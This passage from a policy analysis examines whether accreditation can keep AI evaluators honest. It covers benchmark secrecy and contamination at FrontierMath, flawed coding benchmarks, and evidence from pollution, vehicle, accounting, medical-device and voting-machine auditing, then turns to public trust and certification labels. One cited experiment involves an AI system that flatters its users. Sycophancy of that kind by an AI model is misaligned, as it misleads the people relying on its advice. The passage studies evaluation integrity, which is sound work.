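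A January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known who was paying for their work. In reply, an Epoch AI representative apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but said there was a "verbal agreement" not to train on them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the full terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. Epoch AI could not publicly name OpenAI as a funder without its permission, though it could have told contributors that an AI company was involved.

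Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems so that it could test OpenAI's models independently. This set was not ready when OpenAI announced its score, so nobody outside the company could confirm the result. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still receive the questions. His criticism is fair, because a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them.

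Later results don't suggest that OpenAI gained much from its access. On the hardest problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 per cent of those OpenAI had solutions to and 50 per cent of those Epoch AI had held back, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, though the problems held back may have been easier. On the larger, less difficult set, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems OpenAI had solutions to and 42 per cent of the others. The second group had only 53 problems, so the margin of error on this 10-point gap is about 15 points either way, and the true advantage could be zero or more than 20 points.

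Secrecy about the funding did harm, even though there is no proof that the scores were inflated. Mathematicians could not make an informed choice about taking part, and readers of OpenAI's announcement did not know that the company owned the test. Epoch AI now discloses the arrangement prominently, and it could have done so from the start without revealing any of the test questions.

Keeping the problems private also meant that few people could check them. In May 2026, Epoch AI used AI to review the problems and found apparent fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the set. By then researchers had been citing FrontierMath scores for a year and a half.

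The public programming tests suggest that publication might not have exposed these errors sooner. OpenAI reported the flaws in SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after finding that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. In a LessWrong discussion, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider who had checked the whole test wrote that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable and that the maintainers had not replied to a report of the problem. Publication let this person find the errors but didn't make anyone fix them. A private test could get similar scrutiny if the evaluator paid outside experts to check the questions under a confidentiality agreement and published the error rate they found.

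### What evaluators can safely publish

Publishing test questions, answers and working attacks has serious drawbacks, partly because the evaluator may not be able to tell how much the release has changed later scores. The MuSR result suggests that publishing even half of a test can spoil the rest, which supports ISED's advice to withhold a large share. Publishing a few sample questions is a reasonable compromise, provided the evaluator never uses them in the live test.

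Whether to publish detailed methods is harder to decide. If an evaluator publishes its exact question template and marking rules, a developer can generate thousands of similar questions and train on them. If it publishes neither, outsiders can't judge whether the test measures the right thing. The evaluator could describe the skill being tested, the type of question and how it marks answers, but keep the templates private. Vetted reviewers could see the rest under layered disclosure.

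An evaluator does almost no damage to a test by publishing its scope, the number of questions or volunteers, the margin of error, the source of the funding and the terms on which the developer can see the questions. Knowing that the biology test has a hundred questions, or who paid for it, doesn't help anyone train a model to pass it. The evaluator can also say which version of the model it tested. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would let readers check that the developer released the version that was tested, without revealing how the model works.

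An accreditation body could therefore allow secret questions but refuse to accredit any evaluator that hid its funding or the developer's access to the test. The original FrontierMath contract did nearly the opposite by keeping the funder's name from the public and giving the funder most of the answers.

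## Evidence from other industries on whether accreditation keeps evaluators honest

An accreditation body can forbid hidden funding and leaked questions, but the public also needs to know whether evaluators obey such rules when a client doesn't want them to. It is too early to tell in AI, where Singapore accredited its first testing firms only in October 2026. Other industries have used officially approved checkers for decades, though they may call them certified, licensed or registered rather than accredited.

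Accreditation can improve evaluation in three ways. It can screen out people who lack the skill, change incentives so that an accredited evaluator gains more by telling the truth than by pleasing the client, and punish failure with fines or loss of accreditation. Screening does not stop a skilled evaluator from softening a report, and punishment works only if someone discovers the failure.

### Certified auditors who reported false readings

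The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has made heavily polluting factories hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state pollution board. On paper, the rules were much like those now proposed for AI. The board certified auditors and reassessed them every two years. Each team of four needed degrees in relevant sciences, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could withdraw certification from anyone who filed false reports, but the factories chose and paid their auditors.

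*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement at 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories and required each to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

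Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under both systems with the factories' actual emissions. Auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit under the old rules and about 5 per cent under the new ones. The old system did especially badly on airborne particles, with auditors putting 7 per cent of factories over the limit and the repeat visits putting 59 per cent over it.

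Lack of skill does not explain the false readings, because the auditors in both groups held the same state certification. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, its reports on factories under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit. The trial therefore separates the effect of incentives from the effect of certification, but it cannot measure the effect of certification itself, because no factory used uncertified auditors.

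Under the old rules, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably reporting some measurements they had not taken.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say for certain which part mattered most. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else may have changed that year. Auditors may also have taken more care because the better-paid work gave them more to lose if the board decertified them. If so, the board's power to decertify auditors helped once someone was checking their readings.

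More truthful reports also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 per cent reduction. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties. Its size is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group strongly affect the estimate. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the estimate.

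Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials a say in who audits whom. India's environment ministry issued national rules on 29 August 2025. These also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for civil service exam candidates. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules bar auditors from projects to which they or their firms have financial or professional links. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules leave gaps in transparency and in the division of authority, which could weaken auditors' credibility.

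### Licensed stations that compete for customers

The central fund in Gujarat would probably have achieved little if factories had still chosen their own auditors. Vehicle testing in New York State shows what can happen when the authorities fix the fee but let the client choose the tester.

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and sets the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied. Drivers can therefore shop around for an easier test but not a cheaper one. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and found that each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by a little under a tenth of a percentage point. Since 7 per cent of cars failed, garages passed about one more in every hundred cars that should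 have failed for each extra competitor nearby.

The study was not an experiment, and busy areas may differ from quiet ones in ways the researchers could not measure. But several findings are hard to explain without leniency. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when rivals were nearby. Competition raised pass rates for cars built before 2001, whose results were easier to fake, but had almost no effect on newer ones. It also had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to go elsewhere. Each rival raised pass rates about four times as much at new stations, which needed customers most, as at established ones.

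Every station had a licence, and the state punished some of them. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The leniency might have been worse without these checks, but stations still had a financial reason for it. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer's repairs were worth far more to the station than the test fee.

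An AI developer can be an even more valuable customer. But unlike a driver with a polluting car, who gains nothing from an accurate result, a developer may want to learn about a dangerous flaw before an attacker finds it. A developer probably pressures evaluators less over flaws it can quietly fix than over findings that would delay a release.

The finding about newer cars is also encouraging for anyone designing an AI scheme. For cars built from 2001 onwards, the test allowed only one of the car's self-checks to be incomplete, instead of two. This small change left garages much less room to cheat. Similarly, the evaluator in the biology case would have much less room to cheat if it had to publish in advance which result would count as meaningful, rather than choosing between "a small uplift" and "no meaningful uplift" after seeing the results.

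### Inspections of accountants

American accounting oversees its auditors more closely than most fields oversee their evaluators. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors an incentive to please them, and the system relies on inspections and penalties to counter that incentive. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI modeled on the PCAOB.

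There is reasonable evidence that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, has screened out some weak firms. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors had left the market for listed companies' audits after Congress created the board. Those that left had been of lower quality than those that stayed, and the auditors that replaced them were more willing to warn that a client might fail. Most of these firms left without being expelled, apparently because of the prospect of inspection.

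Inspection also seems to change how the remaining firms behave. Some foreign governments refused to let American inspectors in, so in a 2016 study Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. He found that auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in companies' financial controls, warned more often that a company might fail and tolerated less manipulation of profits. The countries that blocked inspectors may have differed in other ways, but the two groups of auditors had not differed like this before inspections began.

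Recent inspection results are harder to interpret. The board publishes how often each firm signed off accounts without enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with this kind of deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
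| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so these rates don't represent all of a firm's work. PCAOB (2026) also notes in its inspection report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own association, similarly warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) against treating the findings as a complete measure of a firm.

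The rate for the four largest firms together fell from 20 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2025. A drop that large would occur by chance only about once in 14,000 times, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post is sceptical, partly because all four firms improved at once, and suggests that the board or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, may have removed findings inspectors had proposed. It offers no direct proof, and the law keeps the relevant records secret.

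Earlier figures give some support to the view that the rate depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors. It rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent by 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It seems unlikely that audit quality fell so sharply and then recovered so completely within five years, so some of the change probably came from how strictly inspectors judged the audits, or which ones they picked.

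Registration with the board does not guarantee good work. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that in 2025 the board's inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage-firm audits they examined, an improvement on the previous year.

### How politics can weaken an overseer

An overseer's position can also change quickly, as the PCAOB's did in 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill that year that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The board cut its 2026 budget by 9 per cent, to $362.1 million, and its members' pay by about half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025).

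The board has since relaxed some of its rules. In June 2026 it proposed no longer requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September it voted to ease its quality control standard (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). It also planned to close the office that represented investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

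Some of the board's other plans could improve oversight. The new chairman wants inspectors to use firms' own assessments to find risky audits, which might let them inspect more audits (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). But relying on these assessments would give the firms some influence over which audits inspectors choose. The chairman has also promised clearer explanations of the board's decisions and quarterly reports on its progress (Logothetis, *Chairman Logothetis Statement on the PCAOB’s Draft Strategic Goals and Objectives*, 2026).

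An AI accreditation body could face the same pressure, since its decisions would affect some of the richest companies in the world. Its published pass rates would then be a poor measure of evaluators' quality, because it could raise them by being lenient. Scores on tests with planted faults would be harder to inflate if a separate organisation set the tests.

Inspections can also fail because somebody leaks the plans. From 2015 to 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and used them to review the files before the inspectors arrived. Some of the information came from a PCAOB employee, and former PCAOB employees who had moved to KPMG were also involved. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC for this and for cheating on internal training exams. An accreditation body that repeated one in ten AI audits would have the same weakness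 if its staff hoped to work for the evaluators they checked.

Punishment for bad auditing often comes late. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers from auditing listed companies. It found that the firm's failures to follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) affected more than 1,500 company filings over about two and a half years. BF Borgers was registered with the PCAOB and subject to its inspections throughout that period.

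Regulators also find it difficult to punish a firm that the market cannot do without. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four very large audit firms were left. Three years later, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute KPMG over illegal tax shelters if it paid $456 million and met other conditions, and many observers thought officials feared losing another firm. AI has far fewer evaluators, so an accreditation body might hesitate to expel one of the only two that could run a biology trial.

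The board has a milder penalty that would suit AI better. It publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm does not fix the problems within 12 months. PCAOB (2026) announced on 1 September that it had published previously withheld parts of two earlier reports for this reason. An AI accreditation body could do the same with faults in an evaluator's security or staffing, but it should not wait a year to reveal a fault that casts doubt on a published result.

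### Breast implants that an approved body passed

Notified bodies, which check some AI systems under the EU's AI Act, have been checking medical devices for much longer. One of them, the German company TÜV Rheinland, checked the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone while its paperwork described an approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants.

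Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times, always by appointment. According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the visits. French regulators uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

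TÜV Rheinland was a large and experienced certifier, so stricter screening would probably not have kept it out. The company said that PIP had deceived it and that testing the implants was not part of its job. The European court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent, and the Paris appeal court confirmed this in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud came to light.

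Screening was also weak elsewhere in the system. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* made up a hip implant similar in design to ones that had already harmed patients, and took the documents to several notified bodies. One in the Czech Republic was willing to approve it. The journalists had in effect run a proficiency test with a planted fault, which the authorities supervising these bodies could have run themselves.

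The European Commission tightened the rules in 2013. Experts from the Commission and other countries began joining national authorities in assessing notified bodies, which made it harder for one lenient country to approve a weak body for the whole of Europe. The Commission also told notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test samples of devices. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation made unannounced visits compulsory at least once every five years for manufacturers whose quality systems these bodies audit.

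These reforms mainly improved screening and made fraud easier to detect. They did less to change incentives, because manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body. The regulation does make it harder to shop around. A manufacturer must say whether it withdrew an earlier application to another body, and the body it left must alert the others. An AI accreditation body could copy this rule by requiring evaluators to report any developer that ended a contract after seeing early results.

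Stricter screening also slowed certification. The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012, but only 20 had approval under the new regulation when it took full effect in May 2021. Manufacturers faced long waits for certificates, and in 2023 the EU gave many of them until 2027 or 2028 to comply. More bodies have since qualified. An AI scheme that set high standards from the start could create a similar queue, and developers would then press governments to let them release models without waiting.

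### Confidential testing of banks and voting machines

In CBEST, a scheme the Bank of England started in 2014, approved security testers attack British banks and other important financial firms. It is probably the closest existing equivalent to confidential AI evaluation. One company studies who might attack the bank and how, and another then uses those methods on the bank's live systems. Only a small group inside the bank knows that the attack is a test. The bank hires both companies from a list of firms that CREST has accredited for this work, and CREST also examines the people who lead the work.

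Nobody publishes the report on an individual bank, because it would be a guide for criminals. But the bank's regulators help set the scope of the test, see the results and follow up on the bank's plan to fix the weaknesses. The Bank of England and the other regulators have also published summaries of common weaknesses without naming the banks. The public therefore relies on a regulator that has seen the evidence and can act on it, as well as on the testers' accreditation.

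This arrangement weakens the bank's influence over the testers it pays, because a tester that left out a serious weakness would have to mislead the regulator as well as please the bank. CBEST shows that accredited firms can do confidential testing, but there is little evidence of how well the accreditation itself works. There is no public comparison of accredited and unaccredited testers, and no published count of weaknesses that CBEST testers missed.

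In 2020, documents detailing CREST's exams for testers appeared online, apparently from a large security firm, and CREST opened an investigation. Candidates who had seen such documents could have passed without the skill the exams were meant to measure, which would have made the screening less reliable than clients believed.

Voting-machine testing has a clearer record of an accreditation body refusing or suspending laboratories. After experts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology assess a laboratory, the US Election Assistance Commission can accredit it to test voting systems. Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory that tests their machines.

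In 2006 the US Election Assistance Commission declined to give interim accreditation to Ciber, a laboratory that had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems. Ciber was not following its own quality-control procedures and could not document that it had carried out all the required tests. The screening caught these failures, but the commission did not announce its decision. The public learned of it from the *New York Times* in January 2007, two months after congressional elections in which many Americans voted on machines that Ciber had tested. Local officials might have checked those machines more carefully if they had known.

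The commission was more open about its next serious case. In October 2008, days before the presidential election, it suspended another laboratory, SysTest, for not properly validating its test methods, keeping poor records and using unqualified staff. SysTest corrected the problems and regained its accreditation the following year. The suspension is an encouraging example of punishment because it was public, had specific reasons and led to improvements.

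A laboratory could follow every rule and still miss serious flaws. In 2007 California's secretary of state asked University of California researchers to attack three voting systems that had passed federal testing, and within weeks they found serious security flaws in all three. Better screening of laboratories would have done little to catch these flaws, because the required tests did not include a realistic attack.

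### What the better schemes have in common

The schemes with the strongest results have someone else repeat the checker's measurements at times the checker cannot predict. Gujarat's engineering colleges did this with pollution measurements, and PCAOB inspectors do a weaker version by reading the files behind an audit. Where overseers mainly read documents or announced their visits, as with PIP, people who wanted to cheat could prepare. An AI accreditation body should therefore spend more of its budget on repeating evaluations than on reviewing manuals.

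Changing how checkers are paid also seems to help, but only alongside other reforms. New York fixed the fee, but some stations were still lenient because drivers could go elsewhere. Gujarat's randomly assigned auditors could not have paid for proper measurements without a sufficient fee. Any common fund for AI evaluators would similarly need to prevent developers from choosing their evaluator and cover the full cost of the work. It would also need to pay for repeat checks, or an evaluator could keep the fee and do very little.

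Screening has been less effective. It removed weak audit firms and stopped Ciber, but it didn't prevent skilled organisations from producing unreliable results in Gujarat or at PIP. Accreditation based only on staff qualifications and written procedures is therefore unlikely to keep evaluators honest.

The evidence on punishment is the weakest because none of these cases includes a comparison with an otherwise identical scheme that could not withdraw approval. Revoking licences did not end leniency in New York, but the fear of losing certification may have contributed to the results in Gujarat. The difference may be that Gujarat's auditors faced frequent checks and had well-paid work to lose.

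### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Gujarat experiment had 473 factories and dozens of audit firms, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so random assignment would soon send an evaluator back to a developer it had annoyed. The developer could not dismiss the evaluator, but it could answer questions slowly, provide a restricted version of the model or allow too little time. Factories could obstruct auditors too, but sampling pollution requires much less cooperation than testing an unreleased model.

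Having few clients also makes leniency harder to detect. The average New York station tested about 2,450 cars over the four years. If all stations tested similar cars, chance would rarely move a station's pass rate by more than about one percentage point, so a very lenient one would stand out. Suppose instead that an AI evaluator does eight audits and one model in five has a serious problem. Even a perfect evaluator would have about a 17 per cent chance of finding no problems at all:

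0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

The accreditation body would therefore learn very little about the evaluator from a clean record. It would have to rely on planted faults and repeated audits, where each case gives it more information.

AI systems also change much faster than what these industries check. The commission's 2005 voting-machine guidelines had no full replacement until 2021, and manufacturers kept using the older rules after that. A delay like that would make an AI standard useless. Accounting inspectors can review a year-old audit under the same rules, but an evaluator's methods for last year's model may already be out of date.

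The lack of agreed standards may be the hardest problem. In Gujarat the legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditor and the college used the same method to measure them. A reading of 140 from one and 300 from the other was strong evidence that something was wrong. There is no legal limit for uplift, and two honest evaluators could choose different tasks, volunteers and grading guides. If their conclusions differed, the accreditation body might be unable to tell dishonesty from a reasonable disagreement about methods, and would struggle to justify a penalty. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could therefore choose the method most likely to give a mild result.

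In one respect, though, AI evaluations are easier to check than pollution audits. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so a second reading never measures quite the same thing. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and another evaluator can ask it the same questions months later with the same settings. An accreditation body could therefore repeat a large share of the automated tests at low cost.

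## Whether accreditation earns public trust

Repeated audits can make evaluators more honest even if the public never hears about the audits. But accreditation is also supposed to let people rely on conclusions whose evidence they cannot see. People might trust an accredited evaluator too little and ignore a sound warning, or trust a poor one too much and accept its reassurance.

### Confidence that follows quality

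Greater public confidence in AI is warranted and beneficial only if the testing behind it is good. Official statements about AI testing tend to leave this out. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects assurance to increase confidence in AI and so support AI adoption and economic growth. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation expects end users to have more confidence in systems that accredited firms have tested.

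Suppose half of all evaluators are sound, and people rate their confidence in any evaluator at 50 out of 100 because they cannot tell which is which. A lenient scheme raises confidence to 70 in the sound evaluators and 65 in the unsound ones, for an average of 67.5. A strict scheme raises confidence to 60 in the sound evaluators and cuts it to 30 in the unsound ones, for an average of 45. The strict scheme is far more useful because it creates a gap of 30 points between sound and unsound evaluators instead of 5, but a government that measured only average trust would choose the lenient one.

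*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI systems, says developers should show that their systems meet agreed standards "with evidence the public can inspect". A confidential evaluation can't fully meet this condition, but an accreditation body could publish evidence about the evaluators instead, such as how often they find planted faults.

### Whom people want to test AI

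Americans would rather have outsiders test AI than leave it to the companies. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a nationally representative Gallup survey that the consumer group Public Citizen dates to September 2025. In it, 72 per cent of adults said independent experts should conduct safety tests before release, 48 per cent said the government should and 37 per cent said each company should. Respondents could choose more than one tester.

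Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,690 US adults. In the poll, 89 per cent supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and the same share supported requiring companies to publish their safety-test results. The poll therefore doesn't show which requirement people would choose if a thorough review required some secrecy.

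The wording may have raised both figures, since the published answers include no "not sure" category. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), an advocacy group's poll also from June, gave 1,007 likely voters an argument for each side and let them say they were unsure. Sixty-five per cent supported a formal safety review of advanced models, 19 per cent opposed it and 15 per cent were unsure. AIPI also asked who should set safety standards and check that companies meet them. Sixty-two per cent chose the government and 24 per cent chose the companies, but independent evaluators were not an option.

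The public supports testing AI much more firmly than it trusts any particular tester. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56 per cent said they did not know enough to say, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or higher. But when asked whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any single institution. That question was about running AI, so it is only indirect evidence about whom people would trust to test it.

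None of these polls covered accreditation schemes, but they suggest that public trust in one will depend partly on who runs it. Only 9 per cent of the people Verasight polled thought the AI industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, found that Americans ranked scientific organisations and national regulators above AI companies when asked who should determine how AI develops. A scheme designed by developers would probably start with little public trust.

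A government scheme would have a different problem, which is low public trust in government. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that less than half of US adults trust information from government agencies. Views of the government also change with politics. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. By contrast, Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) puts support for independent review at 91 per cent among Democrats and 87 per cent among Republicans. An accreditation body with some independence from the government of the day might keep more of this support, though nobody has tested that. All these surveys are American, so they are weak evidence about Singapore or Europe.

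### What certification labels do to trust

Researchers have tested how people respond to labels on AI products, but not yet how they respond to the accreditation of evaluators. The label studies are a reasonable but imperfect substitute.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults about how far they would trust AI in two situations. Each person chose one with high stakes, such as a medical diagnosis, and one with low stakes, such as a music recommendation. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed, and asked people to imagine that the AI had earned it. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes situations and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Everyone saw the label, so there was no comparison group, and some people may have raised their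 ratings because they guessed what the researchers expected.

Many people did not understand what the label covered. It is based on 35 criteria in four groups: security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". In separate interviews with 12 people, 11 understood security roughly as the label defines it, but only two understood fair user interaction, which includes treating all users equally. The label also did not show how often the AI was right. Some interviewees wanted this information and worried that a label without it could lead to "blind trust". They also wanted to know who the auditors were and to be assured that the auditors had no financial ties to the companies they checked.

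de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used comparison groups and still found that labels raised trust. The largest of their three experiments had 846 participants, in a sample chosen to represent the UK population. Some read that a fictional AI system had a label from a specialist foundation, whose experts had checked it against European criteria. Others read that it had no label. The label raised trust by roughly 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, and the effect was about the same whether the AI judged job applications or recommended music.

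In an earlier experiment with 232 people, de Almeida and colleagues compared a simple label with one that also listed seven general requirements for trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust in the system's competence by about half a point more than the simple one, although it contained no test results. The risk for accreditation bodies is that a longer list of principles makes an evaluator more convincing without giving anyone better evidence.

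Labels can also harm products that don't have them. People who had seen a labelled system trusted the competence of an unlabelled one less. Accreditation might similarly reduce trust in a good university group that had never applied, so the public list should include a note that a lack of accreditation is not a finding of incompetence.

Other experiments found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI, but did raise it among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood these least. This supports the view that an unknown accreditation body would have to earn trust before its accreditation could increase trust in evaluators.

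Most of this research is limited mainly by its use of fictional AI systems. A fictional hiring system has no real error rate, so the research cannot show whether people trusted it too much. A more informative experiment gave 644 people an AI tool for identifying bacterial infestation and varied both its reliability and whether it was certified. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a machine-written summary of the study, reports that certification at first raised trust by about 11 per cent and made people slightly less vigilant. Once people had used the tool, its reliability mattered far more than its certification. Certification also helped users of the unreliable tool follow its advice more often when that advice was correct, so it did more than create false confidence.

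Experience will not correct the public's mistakes for frontier models as it can for a tool that visibly keeps misidentifying bacteria, because people cannot see when an evaluator has missed a model's dangerous ability.

A label with several levels might carry more information than a simple pass. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels. Participants trusted products with higher ratings more, were more inclined to use them and put a higher price on them. They judged unlabelled products about as favourably as those with a middling rating, which suggests that people give an unchecked product the benefit of the doubt.

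People may say they distrust a source and still be influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people interacted with an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered their stated trust but had little effect on how much the system's advice influenced them. A survey showing that people distrust an unaccredited evaluator would therefore not prove that they ignore its conclusions.

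### Detailed results or an expert's endorsement

The best evidence on disclosure comes from a market-like experiment in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), in which participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. One group saw nothing about the systems' quality, another saw each system's accuracy score, and a third saw both that score and one for the quality of the system's data.

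The accuracy score alone helped people avoid poor systems and improved their results enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. It helped less when poor systems dominated the market. People who saw both scores also avoided the poor systems but were too cautious about the good ones. They handed over only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, and their results were around 20 per cent worse than if they had handed over every decision.

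This suggests that a short, relevant measure can be more useful to ordinary people than a large amount of data. But the scores in the experiment were accurate by design, whereas in AI evaluation somebody has to produce the score and people need a reason to believe it. Erlei and colleagues also did not include a group that saw an expert's endorsement, so their experiment does not show whether endorsement works better than disclosure.

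Researchers could test this directly by telling all participants that a model provides "no meaningful uplift" on a harmless stand-in for the biology task. One group would get only this conclusion, a second would also get the full data, a third would get a summary from an accredited evaluator, and a fourth would get both. Within each group, half the participants would judge a sound evaluation and half a flawed one, without knowing which. Some flaws should be visible in the data, such as refusals left switched on, and others should not, such as pressure from the developer. Otherwise the design would favour either disclosure or accreditation.

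The accreditation in the experiment should be imperfect too. Some participants could read summaries from evaluators accredited by a careful body, and others from evaluators accredited by a lax one. Showing half of them the body's record would test whether publishing it helps people tell a careful body from a lax one. Participants should also answer a question about what the accreditation covers, then bet a small sum on whether the summary's conclusion is right.

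The main result would be the gap between people's confidence in sound evaluations and in flawed ones. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the experiment would need about 1,600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in this gap between any two of the four groups. A government could afford to run it before choosing a design for its scheme.

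### What a scheme should publish about itself

To judge a body that accredits confidential work, outsiders would need at least the following.

| What to publish | What outsiders could judge from it | What can stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
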